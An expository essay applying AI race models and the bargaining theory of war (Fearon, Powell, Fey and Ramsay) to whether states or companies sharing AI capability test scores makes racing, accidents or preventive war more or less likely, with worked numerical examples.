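# Whether transparency about relative AI capabilities calms or intensifies races

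## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies each try to build advanced artificial intelligence before the others. The racers seldom know exactly what their relative capability is, meaning how far one racer is ahead of or behind another, as distinct from how good either is in absolute terms. A laboratory can read what its rivals publish and try the products they sell, but it cannot see the models they keep in-house, and a government watching another country's laboratories often sees even less. The more capable racer is the leader, and the less capable one is the laggard. Researchers disagree about whether knowing their relative capability would make racers more or less cautious.

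Two rival states could agree on a set of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves, run them on their best models and show each other the scores. (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a more modest plan for US-China talks, since governments can share testing methods without sharing any results.) Should the rival states exchange scores?

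The case for transparency comes largely from the study of war. Fighting harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on who would win should usually be able to settle on terms instead. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one reason they fail is that each side has private information about its own strength and may gain by bluffing. Shared tests would make bluffing harder. They might also keep a racer from rushing to beat a rival that is not there. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States built the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

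The case against transparency comes from mathematical models of the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that development teams can take greater risks when they know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to skimp on safety to win. They call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from people knowing something true. On this view, the two states should keep their scores secret, at least if the scores are likely to be similar.

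Transparency can calm or intensify the same race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, racers who discover that they are far apart compete less, while racers who discover that they are close cut back on safety. But people who expect transparency to calm races and people who expect it to intensify them also fear different things and imagine the racers revealing different things. The models won't be of much use until those differences are sorted out.

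### Three harms: war, accident and haste

Calming a race may mean making war between the racers less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two routes to such a war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might enter a confrontation each believing it had a good chance of winning. And a government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might be quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

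An accident is a different kind of harm, caused by the technology because its builders took too little care. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of an anthrax outbreak that spread from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk to people outside, without anyone deciding to attack. The gravest AI accident would be people losing control of a system much more capable than themselves. "Disaster" in the race models includes this and lesser accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states have far more control over the risk of accidents than over the outbreak of war, since they can always choose to work more slowly.

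An arms race also wastes money, even if it ends peacefully, and its speed can be dangerous even when nobody neglects safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines this second problem. In their model, the danger depends on the distance between the most capable AI and a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations and advances at its own rate. Two firms may each work as carefully as anyone knows how and still get too far ahead of the threshold. The remedy is pacing, which means holding the growth of capability to the rate at which safety improves.

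Rendall and colleagues also list the danger that a country might race and be overtaken. Being overtaken would harm that country, but its rival would count it as a success. This danger matters a good deal to an official deciding whether to share test results, but is much less relevant to whether sharing makes the race as a whole more dangerous.

Transparency can reduce one of these harms and increase another, so whether it calms a race depends on which harm is being counted. If the two states exchange scores and find them nearly equal, neither can expect an easy victory in a fight, so war through overconfidence becomes less likely. But each also learns that a little haste might decide the race, so the risk of an accident rises, and spending probably does too. If the scores are far apart, the leader has room to be careful and the laggard may give up, which would reduce both accident risk and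 spending. But the laggard may also conclude that its position will only get worse and consider attacking before it does, which is called a preventive attack.

### Four things a racer can reveal

The word "transparency" is just as imprecise. Test scores are information about standing, meaning who is ahead and by how much. This section's opening arguments, both for and against, were mostly about standing.

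A second kind of information concerns conduct, meaning whether a rival is slowing down or speeding up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model by the same two economists, in which two firms advance side by side at the same speed until one of them stops. Both firms know their relative positions at the start, but each needs to know whether the other has stopped, because once the danger is high enough each would prefer to stop if its rival does too. In practice, a government could easily have one kind of information without the other. If it exchanged scores with its rival only once, in January, it would learn its standing that month but nothing about what the rival did in February. A series of exchanges would begin to give a picture of conduct.

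A racer can also reveal how careful it is, such as what tests it runs before a release, how it guards its models, and what it does when a test goes badly. It can also reveal its intentions, such as what it means to do with advanced AI or whether it would accept a pause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much the same distinction in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*. He judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good for both people now alive and future generations, but did not say the same of openness about capabilities.

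The weakness of information about intentions is that people can say what they intend without being bound by it. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. They had publicly stated compatible intentions, but this was not enough because neither could count on what the other's company would do.

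It is difficult to reveal one of these four things without giving away some of another. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials arguing that talks about safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a reason for Washington to hold the talks, but it might also be a reason for Beijing to say little in them. Some safety tests necessarily measure militarily useful skills, such as the ability to break into a computer network.

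Much of the dispute over transparency arises because people have different kinds of information in mind. Those who believe transparency sustains restraint are often thinking of information about how competitors behave, while those who believe it sets off a race are usually thinking of information about who is ahead, so both can be right.

### The parts of a race model

The models share a few components. The most important is the safety-performance tradeoff, the assumption that effort or time spent on safety slows a racer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the laggard 0.8. If both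 choose complete safety, their scores are 0 and −0.2, and the leader wins. If the laggard alone cuts its safety level to 0.7, its score rises to 0.1 and it wins, but with a 30% chance of disaster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies developing a technology. Over at least five rounds, they chose between safe and unsafe development, and the player who had made the most development steps at the end won. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe option.

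The tradeoff between safety and speed is still an assumption. Where safety work also makes a model more reliable and so more useful, it may slow development only a little, and the argument for secrecy is then much weaker. Subtracting safety from capability also creates a problem for shared tests, because outsiders can probably measure something closer to the score than to the underlying capability. A rival with a capability of 1.1 and complete safety would score 0.1, the same as the reckless laggard, and an observer could not tell them apart from the score alone.

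Enmity is how much worse a racer finds a rival's safe victory than its own. Armstrong and colleagues give a racer's own safe victory the value 1, a disaster the value 0, and a rival's safe victory the value 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A racer with zero enmity does not mind who wins. At the maximum of one, the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. For a racer with an enmity of 0.2, seeing the rival win safely is worth 0.8, which is a disappointment but nothing like a catastrophe. (People can hate each other more than the scale allows, to the point of preferring disaster to a rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out.)

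To predict what racers will do, the modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices, one for each racer, where no racer can gain by changing only its own choice. In a simple invented game, two evenly matched racers, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. A careful racer carries no risk of disaster, while a hasty one carries a 30% risk if it wins. A hasty racer always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average value of the outcome to A. The game is symmetrical, so swapping the roles gives B's values.

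| A's choice | B's choice | Value to A, enmity 1 | Value to A, enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| hasty | careful | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| careful | hasty | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| hasty | hasty | 0.35 | 0.63 |

At an enmity of 1, each racer does better by being hasty, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to be hasty, although each would get more (0.50 instead of 0.35) if both were careful. At an enmity of 0.2, there are two equilibria. If both racers are careful, neither has a reason to change, since being hasty would lower its payoff from 0.90 to 0.70. If both are hasty, neither has a reason to become careful alone, since that would lower its payoff from 0.63 to 0.56. Which equilibrium they end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. Real racers don't need to calculate these payoffs to reach an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest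 that they might get there in steps, each reducing its safety a little in response to the other's last reduction.

The models cover three cases, which differ in what racers know about capabilities. To illustrate, two players are each dealt a card numbered from 1 to 10 that stands for their capability. With no information, neither player sees either card. With private information, each player sees only its own card. With public information, both players see both cards. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the no-information case was close to the truth, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would succeed. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower limit, because real states will have at least some idea of how to build the technology. Today's racers constantly test their own models, so the private case looks like the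 natural starting point. Transparency about relative capabilities means moving from there towards the public case.

Testing a rival's deployed models, the ones in public use, would rarely give a complete picture of its capabilities, because the rival may also have internal models, which it has built but not released. If a company finishes a model in March and releases it in September, a rival testing the company's products in August is measuring the previous model. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models. Such an agreement could teach each company a good deal about the safety of the other's products, but little about its internal models.

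### From companies to states

Some of these models have companies as their players. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms and remark in footnotes that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues refer only to "teams", while Emery-Xu and colleagues model states. Applying a model of companies to states is reasonable up to a point, because the algebra is the same for any two parties that each want to be ahead, share a danger and cannot see everything the other does.

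But states, unlike companies, can use force. A company that learns it is losing can spend more, merge with another or leave the market. A state can also bomb or sabotage its rival's data centres. A model that leaves out force may be useful for studying accidents and haste, but it cannot be used to tell whether transparency makes war more or less likely.

States also spy on a scale that few companies can match. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which describes games in which people played out an AI race, lists the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithmic secrets among the most common moves in all the games. A lead that a rival can steal is worth less than the test scores suggest, and publishing the scores helps the rival's spies choose their targets.

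States also have no court to enforce a deal. Fearon points out that the threat of government reprisal keeps people in a well-ordered country from settling disputes by violence, and that no agency can make a comparable threat against states. Two companies could in principle pause under a regulator with the power to punish whichever cheated, but two great powers have to rely on what each can see of the other and how each could respond.

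The stakes also differ between firms and states, in ways that could make restraint either easier or harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society. A government has more reason than a company to count them. But enmity is likely to be greater between rival states than between rival firms, since a state that loses may fear for its independence, not just its market share. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the prize could be so large, and the shift in power so abrupt, that it makes little sense to describe such a race as bargaining over shares of a pie, as theorists who favour disclosure have usually described disputes between states.

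## Why hidden strength can cause war, and what revealing it would change

Two sides that go to war could have agreed on its outcome beforehand and avoided the losses from fighting. Fearon argues that a theory of war therefore has to explain why they failed to reach such an agreement. It isn't enough to show that a government expected to gain more from war than it would lose, because the government would have done better still by getting similar terms without fighting.

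### The settlements that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory, that they can divide at any point. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A *c*A and costs B *c*B. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*A to A, so A should prefer any larger share. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*B to B, so B should prefer any division that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. Both states do better than fighting if A's share is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c*A + *c*B, so it exists whenever fighting costs either state anything.

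Fearon illustrates it with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, less the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. He measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares little about the disputed territory has high costs even if few of its soldiers would die.

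The result assumes that the states can divide the prize finely, that they don't prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to its average payoff, and that they know there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Disagreement about that probability can hide the bargaining range. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values the war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with this kind of disagreement about relative strength.

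Fearon thinks this explanation is incomplete. Two rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. Both should realise this, so they could compare what they know, agree on an estimate and settle. Private information causes war only if something keeps the two sides from sharing it.

### An offer that the other side might refuse

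An example shows how hidden strength can cause war. The prize is again 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A wins with probability 0.4 if B is strong and 0.8 if B is weak, but only B knows which it is. A makes one final offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

A strong B wins with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.5 to it. A weak B wins with probability 0.2, so war is worth only 0.1. If A offers 0.5, either kind of B accepts and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B refuses, and the resulting war is worth 0.3 to A.

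Suppose A thinks the odds are even. The low offer brings A 0.9 half the time and 0.3 half the time, for an average of 0.6. That is more than the certain 0.5 from the generous offer, so A makes the low offer, and war follows half the time. More generally, if *q* is the chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.9 − 0.6*q* to A, which is more than 0.5 whenever *q* is below two thirds. A can accept this risk of war without being reckless or mistaken, because the generous offer concedes more than necessary if B is weak.

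If A knows B's strength, it offers 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one. B accepts either way, so there is no war. There is also no war if neither side knows B's strength. War is then worth 0.3 to B on average, so A offers 0.3 and B accepts. The table compares the three information cases when B is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| Who knows B's strength | A's offer | Chance of war | Average value to A | Average value to B |
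|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (no information) | 0.3 | none | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| only B (private information) | 0.1 | one half | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| both (public information) | 0.5 or 0.1 | none | 0.7 | 0.3 |

War occurs only when each side knows its own strength but not its rival's. Making both sides' strengths public removes the danger, which is also absent when neither side knows even its own strength.

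*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models states that can pay to learn their own strength through secret exercises and weapons tests. Peace holds when learning is so expensive that no state does it. When it is cheap, the state always learns, and there is some risk of war. The risk is highest at moderate cost, when the rival cannot tell whether the state has learned anything and so cannot tell what offer it would accept. An AI developer that tests its own models and keeps the results secret is learning its strength in the same way.

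*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* proposes that states are on average more prudent when a war's outcome is harder to predict. Similarly, Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire* (2017) describes a study arguing that an even balance between two sides discourages an attack, because other countries that joined the war could more easily change the result. These arguments don't contradict the table, because they concern uncertainty that both sides share, as in its top row, whereas Fearon's argument concerns what one side knows and the other doesn't.

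### Why B cannot simply say that it is strong

If A believed claims of strength, it would offer 0.5 to any B that made one. A weak B would then get 0.5 by lying and 0.1 by telling the truth, so it would lie. A knows this and ignores the claim, even when it is true. Fearon proves more generally that claims B can make without giving anything up change neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

He finds the same pattern in July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect some bluster from St Petersburg. Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia would have said something like this whether or not it meant to fight, so the warning changed few minds in Berlin.

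A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army. But Fearon points out that such signals often work because they create a real danger of war. A safe and reliable way to prove strength would be much better, and armies have sometimes found one.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, describes the Confederate siege of Munfordville, a Kentucky town held by Union troops during the American Civil War. The Confederates repeatedly demanded the town's surrender, but the Union commander, John Wilder, thought their claims of overwhelming numbers were a bluff. By the last demand, the claims were true because an army of about 24,000 had arrived. Wilder said that if the force was so large, the Confederates had no reason not to let him see it. A Confederate general took him along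 the lines, and after counting the guns he surrendered, which spared both sides another battle.

Once strong states can prove their strength, weak ones can no longer hide their weakness, because an opponent will take silence as a sign of it. In the example, if A knows that a strong B would have shown its strength, A will offer 0.1 to a B that has shown nothing.

So a weak state with a strong reputation has the most to lose from transparency. Suppose A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B is strong. A offers 0.5, which even a strong B would accept, and a weak B gets 0.4 more than it would if A knew it was weak. A strong B gets 0.5 whether or not A knows its strength, because A makes the final offer and never gives more than it must. It would gain from proving its strength only if it could bargain for a share of what both sides save by avoiding war. Transparency can increase the two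 states' combined payoff without making the one with the secret better off.

Partial disclosure can even be worse than none. Fey shows that new information can raise the risk of war, because it changes what each side expects from a war and therefore what that side demands. Suppose again that A puts the chance of a strong B at three in four, so it offers 0.5 and there is no war. A then receives a rough intelligence report, which half the time proves that B is strong and half the time puts the odds at even. In the second case A switches to the low offer and faces an even chance of war. The overall risk of war is therefore one in four with the rough report, but zero with no report or a complete one.

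### What a better negotiation could do without disclosure

The war in the example happens partly because A makes a single final offer. Several rounds of talks, or a mediator, might keep the peace without B revealing anything. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) addresses this possibility for every procedure in which either side can always reject the terms and fight. It uses a theorem called the revelation principle, under which any outcome of a complicated negotiation could also be reached in a simple one where each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

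Fey and Ramsay's answer depends on what the states are uncertain about. Suppose both know the probability of victory, but neither knows how costly the other would find a war. A mediator can propose that each side take a share equal to its chance of winning. War would give each side the same share on average, minus its costs, so both accept whether their costs are high or low, and neither has to reveal them. The drawback for a state with low costs is that it can expect no better terms than one with high costs. Fey and Ramsay prove that every procedure that always keeps the peace has this feature, since otherwise a state with high costs would pretend that its costs were low.

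Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with because the states have no agreed probability to base the shares on. A peaceful procedure must still give a weak B as much as a strong one, or the weak B will imitate the strong one. In the example, every B must therefore get at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.5 for A. If the chance of a strong B is one half, war is worth 0.5 to A on average, so an even split is just enough for both. If the chance is one quarter, war is worth 0.6 to A on average. A strong B still requires 0.5, so the two states together require 1.1, which is more than the 1 available.

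The general condition, for cases where only B's strength is in doubt, compares two numbers. One is the total cost of war to both sides. The other is the gap between A's average chance of winning and its chance against the strongest possible B. Some procedure can guarantee peace if the total cost is at least as large as the gap, and otherwise none can. With a one-quarter chance of a strong B, A's average chance of winning is 0.7 and its chance against a strong B is 0.4. The gap of 0.3 is larger than the total cost of 0.2. (A rich third country could make up the difference by adding a subsidy of 0.1 to the prize.)

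When the chance that B is strong is between one half and two thirds, therefore, the final-offer rule causes the war, and a mediator could prevent it. When the chance is below one half, even the best negotiation leaves some risk of war unless somebody pays a subsidy or B's strength becomes known. Disclosure is most useful when A is fairly confident that B is weak but might be wrong.

### Why states keep secrets anyway

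In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) consider two states that start with no secrets from each other, invest in their forces, and then bargain. Across a large class of models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about exactly how strong it has become, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the reason as that each state wants a better bargain.

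A small change to the worked example shows how such guessing can arise. Suppose B starts out weak and can secretly become strong by spending 0.1. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, and B would do better not to arm. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer 0.1, and B would do better to arm and fight, which would leave it with 0.4 after the expense of arming. So in equilibrium A can't be sure either way. B arms two thirds of the time, A offers 0.5 three quarters of the time, and war breaks out when B has armed and A offers only 0.1, which happens one time in six.

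In this version, B gains 0.4 on average, the same as it would get by arming openly, so secrecy brings it no benefit in the long run. But whenever A makes a generous offer, B does better if it hasn't paid to arm. B might therefore agree in advance to a rule of openness and later, having saved the money, regret it. Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori also model states that can reveal their military capabilities perfectly, and that the result is peace.

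Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute a related finding to Kydd's *Arms races and arms control* (2000), that states seen as relatively weak tend to arm in private to get better terms. Kydd's own summary instead emphasizes that an arms race helps to settle doubt about whether one or both states in a dispute can bear the strain of higher military spending. The race may even make war less likely, because it reduces uncertainty about relative power.

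If Kydd is right, racing reveals how strong each side is, and stopping a race may leave rivals dangerously uncertain of each other's strength. But racing is an expensive way to reveal strength, and a bad one when the technology might cause a disaster during development. Shared tests would be attractive if they could give the same information without a race.

### Strength that showing would destroy

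Wilder's ride along the lines worked because seeing the Confederate guns did not help him beat them. Revealing a secret plan, however, can help the enemy counter it. In 1904, Japan thought it had about a 50 percent chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while the Russians felt almost certain of victory and refused to make serious concessions. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. According to Fearon, they could not expect the Russians to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they meant to win might have made winning less likely.

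To include this problem in the worked example, suppose a strong B owes its 0.6 chance of victory to a secret, and that its chance would fall to 0.4 if A learned the secret and prepared for it. Before disclosure, fighting is worth 0.5 to B. After disclosure, fighting is worth 0.3 to B and 0.5 to A, so B could get at most 0.5 in a settlement and would probably get less. B therefore has no reason to disclose, even if it could do so for free and A would fully believe it.

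Lindsey builds a full model around this idea and finds that weak states may also stay silent for military reasons. In 1943 the Allies deceived Germany into thinking they might invade Greece, although they had no large army ready to do it. Germany moved troops away from Sicily, the real target. An opponent that overestimates a state may defend the wrong places, so in Lindsey's model war can result from too much pessimism as well as too much optimism. The standard remedy is to give states a way to prove what they have, but it fails here because they decline to use it.

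States don't always hide their strength. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* examines capabilities that depend on secrecy. Keeping them secret has a political drawback, because a rival won't be impressed by strength it doesn't know about. The paper finds that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if someone could duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it. States may also reveal a weapon for reasons other than informing a rival. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses showing a rival just enough of a weapon to make it waste money on defences.

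Some AI capabilities probably lose value when they are revealed, while others don't. A model that is very good at mathematics stays good at it after rivals find out. But a model that can break into a particular military network loses much of its value if a demonstration shows the defenders which flaws to repair. Sharing the model's score on practice networks would reveal less about those flaws, but it would also be weaker evidence that the model could break into the real network.

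### Known strength and unknown resolve

States that agree about their relative strength could still go to war if they are unsure of each other's resolve, or willingness to fight. Resolve depends on how much a state values the prize and how much suffering it will accept, and weapons tests measure neither. Fey and Ramsay cite Britain in the 1930s, which knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. They contrast this with 1973, when Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

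Suppose shared tests convince A and B that each would have an even chance in a war. Fighting would take 0.1 from A's payoff and either 0.1 or 0.4 from B's, with equal probability. Only B knows which. A determined B (the one that would lose 0.1) accepts nothing below 0.4, while a reluctant B accepts 0.1. If A offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 for certain. If it offers 0.1, half the time it keeps 0.9 and half the time it fights a war worth 0.4 to it, for an average of 0.65. Because 0.65 is more than 0.6, A gambles again, and war again comes half the time.

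The tests still help, because now that both states know the probability of victory, a mediator can propose an even split, which A and every version of B prefer to war. If strength had stayed hidden, the problem might have had no solution. The states still have to accept the mediator's proposal instead of trying for more.

Fearon questioned how often hidden strength causes wars. If it often did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude from an opponent's stubbornness that the opponent is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very commonly draw conclusions about an opponent's resolve in this way. He suggested that disagreements about strength may come less from hidden information than from the difficulty of the question, which can lead analysts in two capitals to reach different answers from similar facts. Sharing more facts would do less to settle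 that kind of disagreement.

### How well AI fits the theory

The theory applies only if states can divide what they are competing for. Fearon thinks that most disputes meet this condition, because governments can add money or concessions on other matters until both sides accept the division. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Governments in an AI race could likewise bargain over sales of advanced chips, access to each other's models or limits on military uses.

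Emery-Xu and colleagues object that a decisive technology can't be divided, and they quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. But even an enormous prize can be divided. A leader could promise the laggard a portion of the wealth, or a veto over some uses of the technology. The leader might then become strong enough to take it all back, however, and the laggard knows this. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, and better tests of AI capabilities would not solve it.

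Fearon describes a similar difficulty with land. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, largely because it feared he would use the advantage to press for more. Fearon adds that such a war requires even the smallest possible concession to shift the military balance sharply. The objection is therefore convincing if one last step in AI development would bring most of the power. If AI adds to a country's strength gradually, the two sides can keep adjusting their terms, and the bargaining range remains a reasonable guide.

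The theory also depends on *p*, the probability of winning a war, and it isn't clear that AI test scores help much in estimating it. A model's skill at programming or science becomes military power only after somebody builds it into weapons, planning and intelligence, and the outcome of a war still depends on geography, allies and older forces. Two governments could trust each other's scores completely and still disagree about who would win. Cannon posed the same problem in the fifteenth century. According to a 2025 study by Tchaouchev, cited by Gibilisco and colleagues, uncertainty about what cannon could do fuelled conflict until their use in battle brought states' beliefs into line. Laboratory tests of AI give states much weaker evidence of military strength than battles do.

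Nuclear weapons make the scores even less important, at least for the largest wars. If each side can destroy the other, war would be so destructive that the bargaining range is very wide, and Fey and Ramsay's condition for peace holds easily even if neither side knows the other's strength. This could change if AI let one side disable the other's arsenal. Unless that happens, misjudged strength is more likely to matter in less destructive conflicts, such as sabotage or attacks on computer networks. Tests of offensive hacking skill probably predict the outcome of those conflicts better than any other AI test, but their results are also among those a government would be least willing to share.

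## When learning the truth gives a reason to attack

In the bargaining examples so far, telling A how strong B was removed the danger of war, because the two sides could then agree on a division that matched their relative strength, which stayed the same afterwards. If B is growing stronger, however, the division will stop matching their strength, and B will be able to demand a better one, even if it promises now not to. This is the commitment problem, Fearon's second main explanation of war, and it can lead to a preventive attack even when neither side has any secrets.

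### A rival that may be rising

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both. A would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.2 from the fighting, so a war today is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A and 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 to B. If they fight tomorrow, the winner takes only tomorrow's prize, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting.

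If B is rising, it will be certain to win a war tomorrow, so it will accept no less than 0.9 of tomorrow's prize. That leaves at most 0.1 for A. Even if B hands over all of today's prize, A gets only 1.1 from peace. It would get 1.2 from war, so it attacks.

Both sides would prefer a deal in which A got all of today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's. A would have 1.3 instead of 1.2, and B would have 0.7 instead of 0.4. But A knows today that B will be able to keep 0.9 of tomorrow's prize, whatever B has promised.

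Now suppose A doesn't know whether B is rising. If B isn't, A will still have a 0.7 chance of winning tomorrow, so it can count on a share of 0.6. If A thinks a rise is 50% likely, it expects a share of 0.35 tomorrow. Peace is then worth up to 1.35, and A doesn't attack. If A learns that B is rising, the value of peace drops to 1.1 and A attacks.

The truth can also prevent a war. If A thinks B is 90% likely to rise, it expects only 0.15 tomorrow, and peace is worth at most 1.15, so A attacks. Proof that B is not rising would raise the value of peace to 1.6, and A would not attack.

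| A's estimate of the chance that B is rising | Most that peace is worth to A | Value of war to A | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 1.20 | keeps the peace |
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.20 | keeps the peace |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.20 | either |
| 90% | 1.15 | 1.20 | attacks |
| 100% | 1.10 | 1.20 | attacks |

The effect of a full-disclosure rule therefore depends on how frightened A already is. If A's estimate is 50%, A does not attack under secrecy, but disclosure leads to war half the time. If A's estimate is 90%, A always attacks under secrecy, and disclosure prevents war one time in ten. If war were less harmful to A, A would attack on weaker suspicions, and disclosure would prevent more wars.

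Making disclosure voluntary may not protect a rising B, because A can infer from B's silence that it is rising, just as it can infer that a silent state is weak. When A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is rising, B must give A at least 0.85 of today's prize to keep the peace. If B could prove it was not rising, it would have to give only 0.6. A B that is not rising would therefore take a test, and A would attack any B that refused.

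### How large the shift in power has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of war. Let *M* be what a side can secure by fighting, and *V* the total value of everything the two sides have to divide. Leaving aside the discount that Powell applies to future payoffs, war is unavoidable if

*M*B(tomorrow) − *M*B(today) > *V* − [*M*A(today) + *M*B(today)].

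The left side is the growth in B's power, and the right side is what the two sides save by not fighting today. In the example, B could secure 0.4 by fighting today and 0.9 by fighting tomorrow, a gain of 0.5. War today would leave the two sides with 1.6 out of 2, so peace saves 0.4. Because the gain is larger than the saving, B can't make an offer that would satisfy A and that B would also keep.

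A smaller shift in power is enough if the sides are competing over benefits that last for many years. In Powell's restatement of Fearon's model, power shifts once and permanently, and a very patient state prefers to fight now if *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *D* is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. No fall is large enough if war destroys half or more, because *D* cannot be greater than 1.

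The same inequality applies if striking first improves a state's chances. Suppose again that war destroys a tenth of the benefits. If a state's chance of winning is more than about 11 points higher when it attacks than when its rival does, then however the prize is divided, at least one side will prefer to attack. Secret access to a rival's computer networks might give this kind of advantage, since it lasts only until the rival finds and repairs the flaw that allows it.

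Powell also answers the objection that rivals cannot divide a decisive technology. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war would give them, and both would prefer this to war because it avoids the losses from fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, or the winner might use the technology to take everything else, so the problem is again one of commitment.

In Powell's reading, better information made war more likely in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan of the British Foreign Office thought Hitler might want to expand further east but did not want to jump to that conclusion. Britain and France made a series of concessions, hoping to satisfy Hitler. By the last days of August 1939, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted land in the East. Britain had learned that it faced an opponent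 it would rather fight than satisfy, but it had learned more about Hitler's aims than about Germany's strength.

Learning about aims can also have the opposite effect. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. Limited containment of the rising state makes false displays of friendship less rewarding, so genuine ones are easier to believe. The declining state can then tolerate even a large shift in power. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. If this is right, a test score that shows a rival catching up is most dangerous when the state reading it has already decided the rival is hostile.

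Powell describes another reason to attack, which does not depend on a shift in power. A state that can deter its rival only by spending heavily on arms every year may prefer a single war to the continuing expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An expensive AI race that lasted decades might create a similar temptation. Transparency would reduce that temptation if it allowed both sides to spend less.

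### When the rise is a choice

In the two-period example, B's rise simply happens, like population growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments decide to make. They show that if everyone can see the decision to invest, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds.

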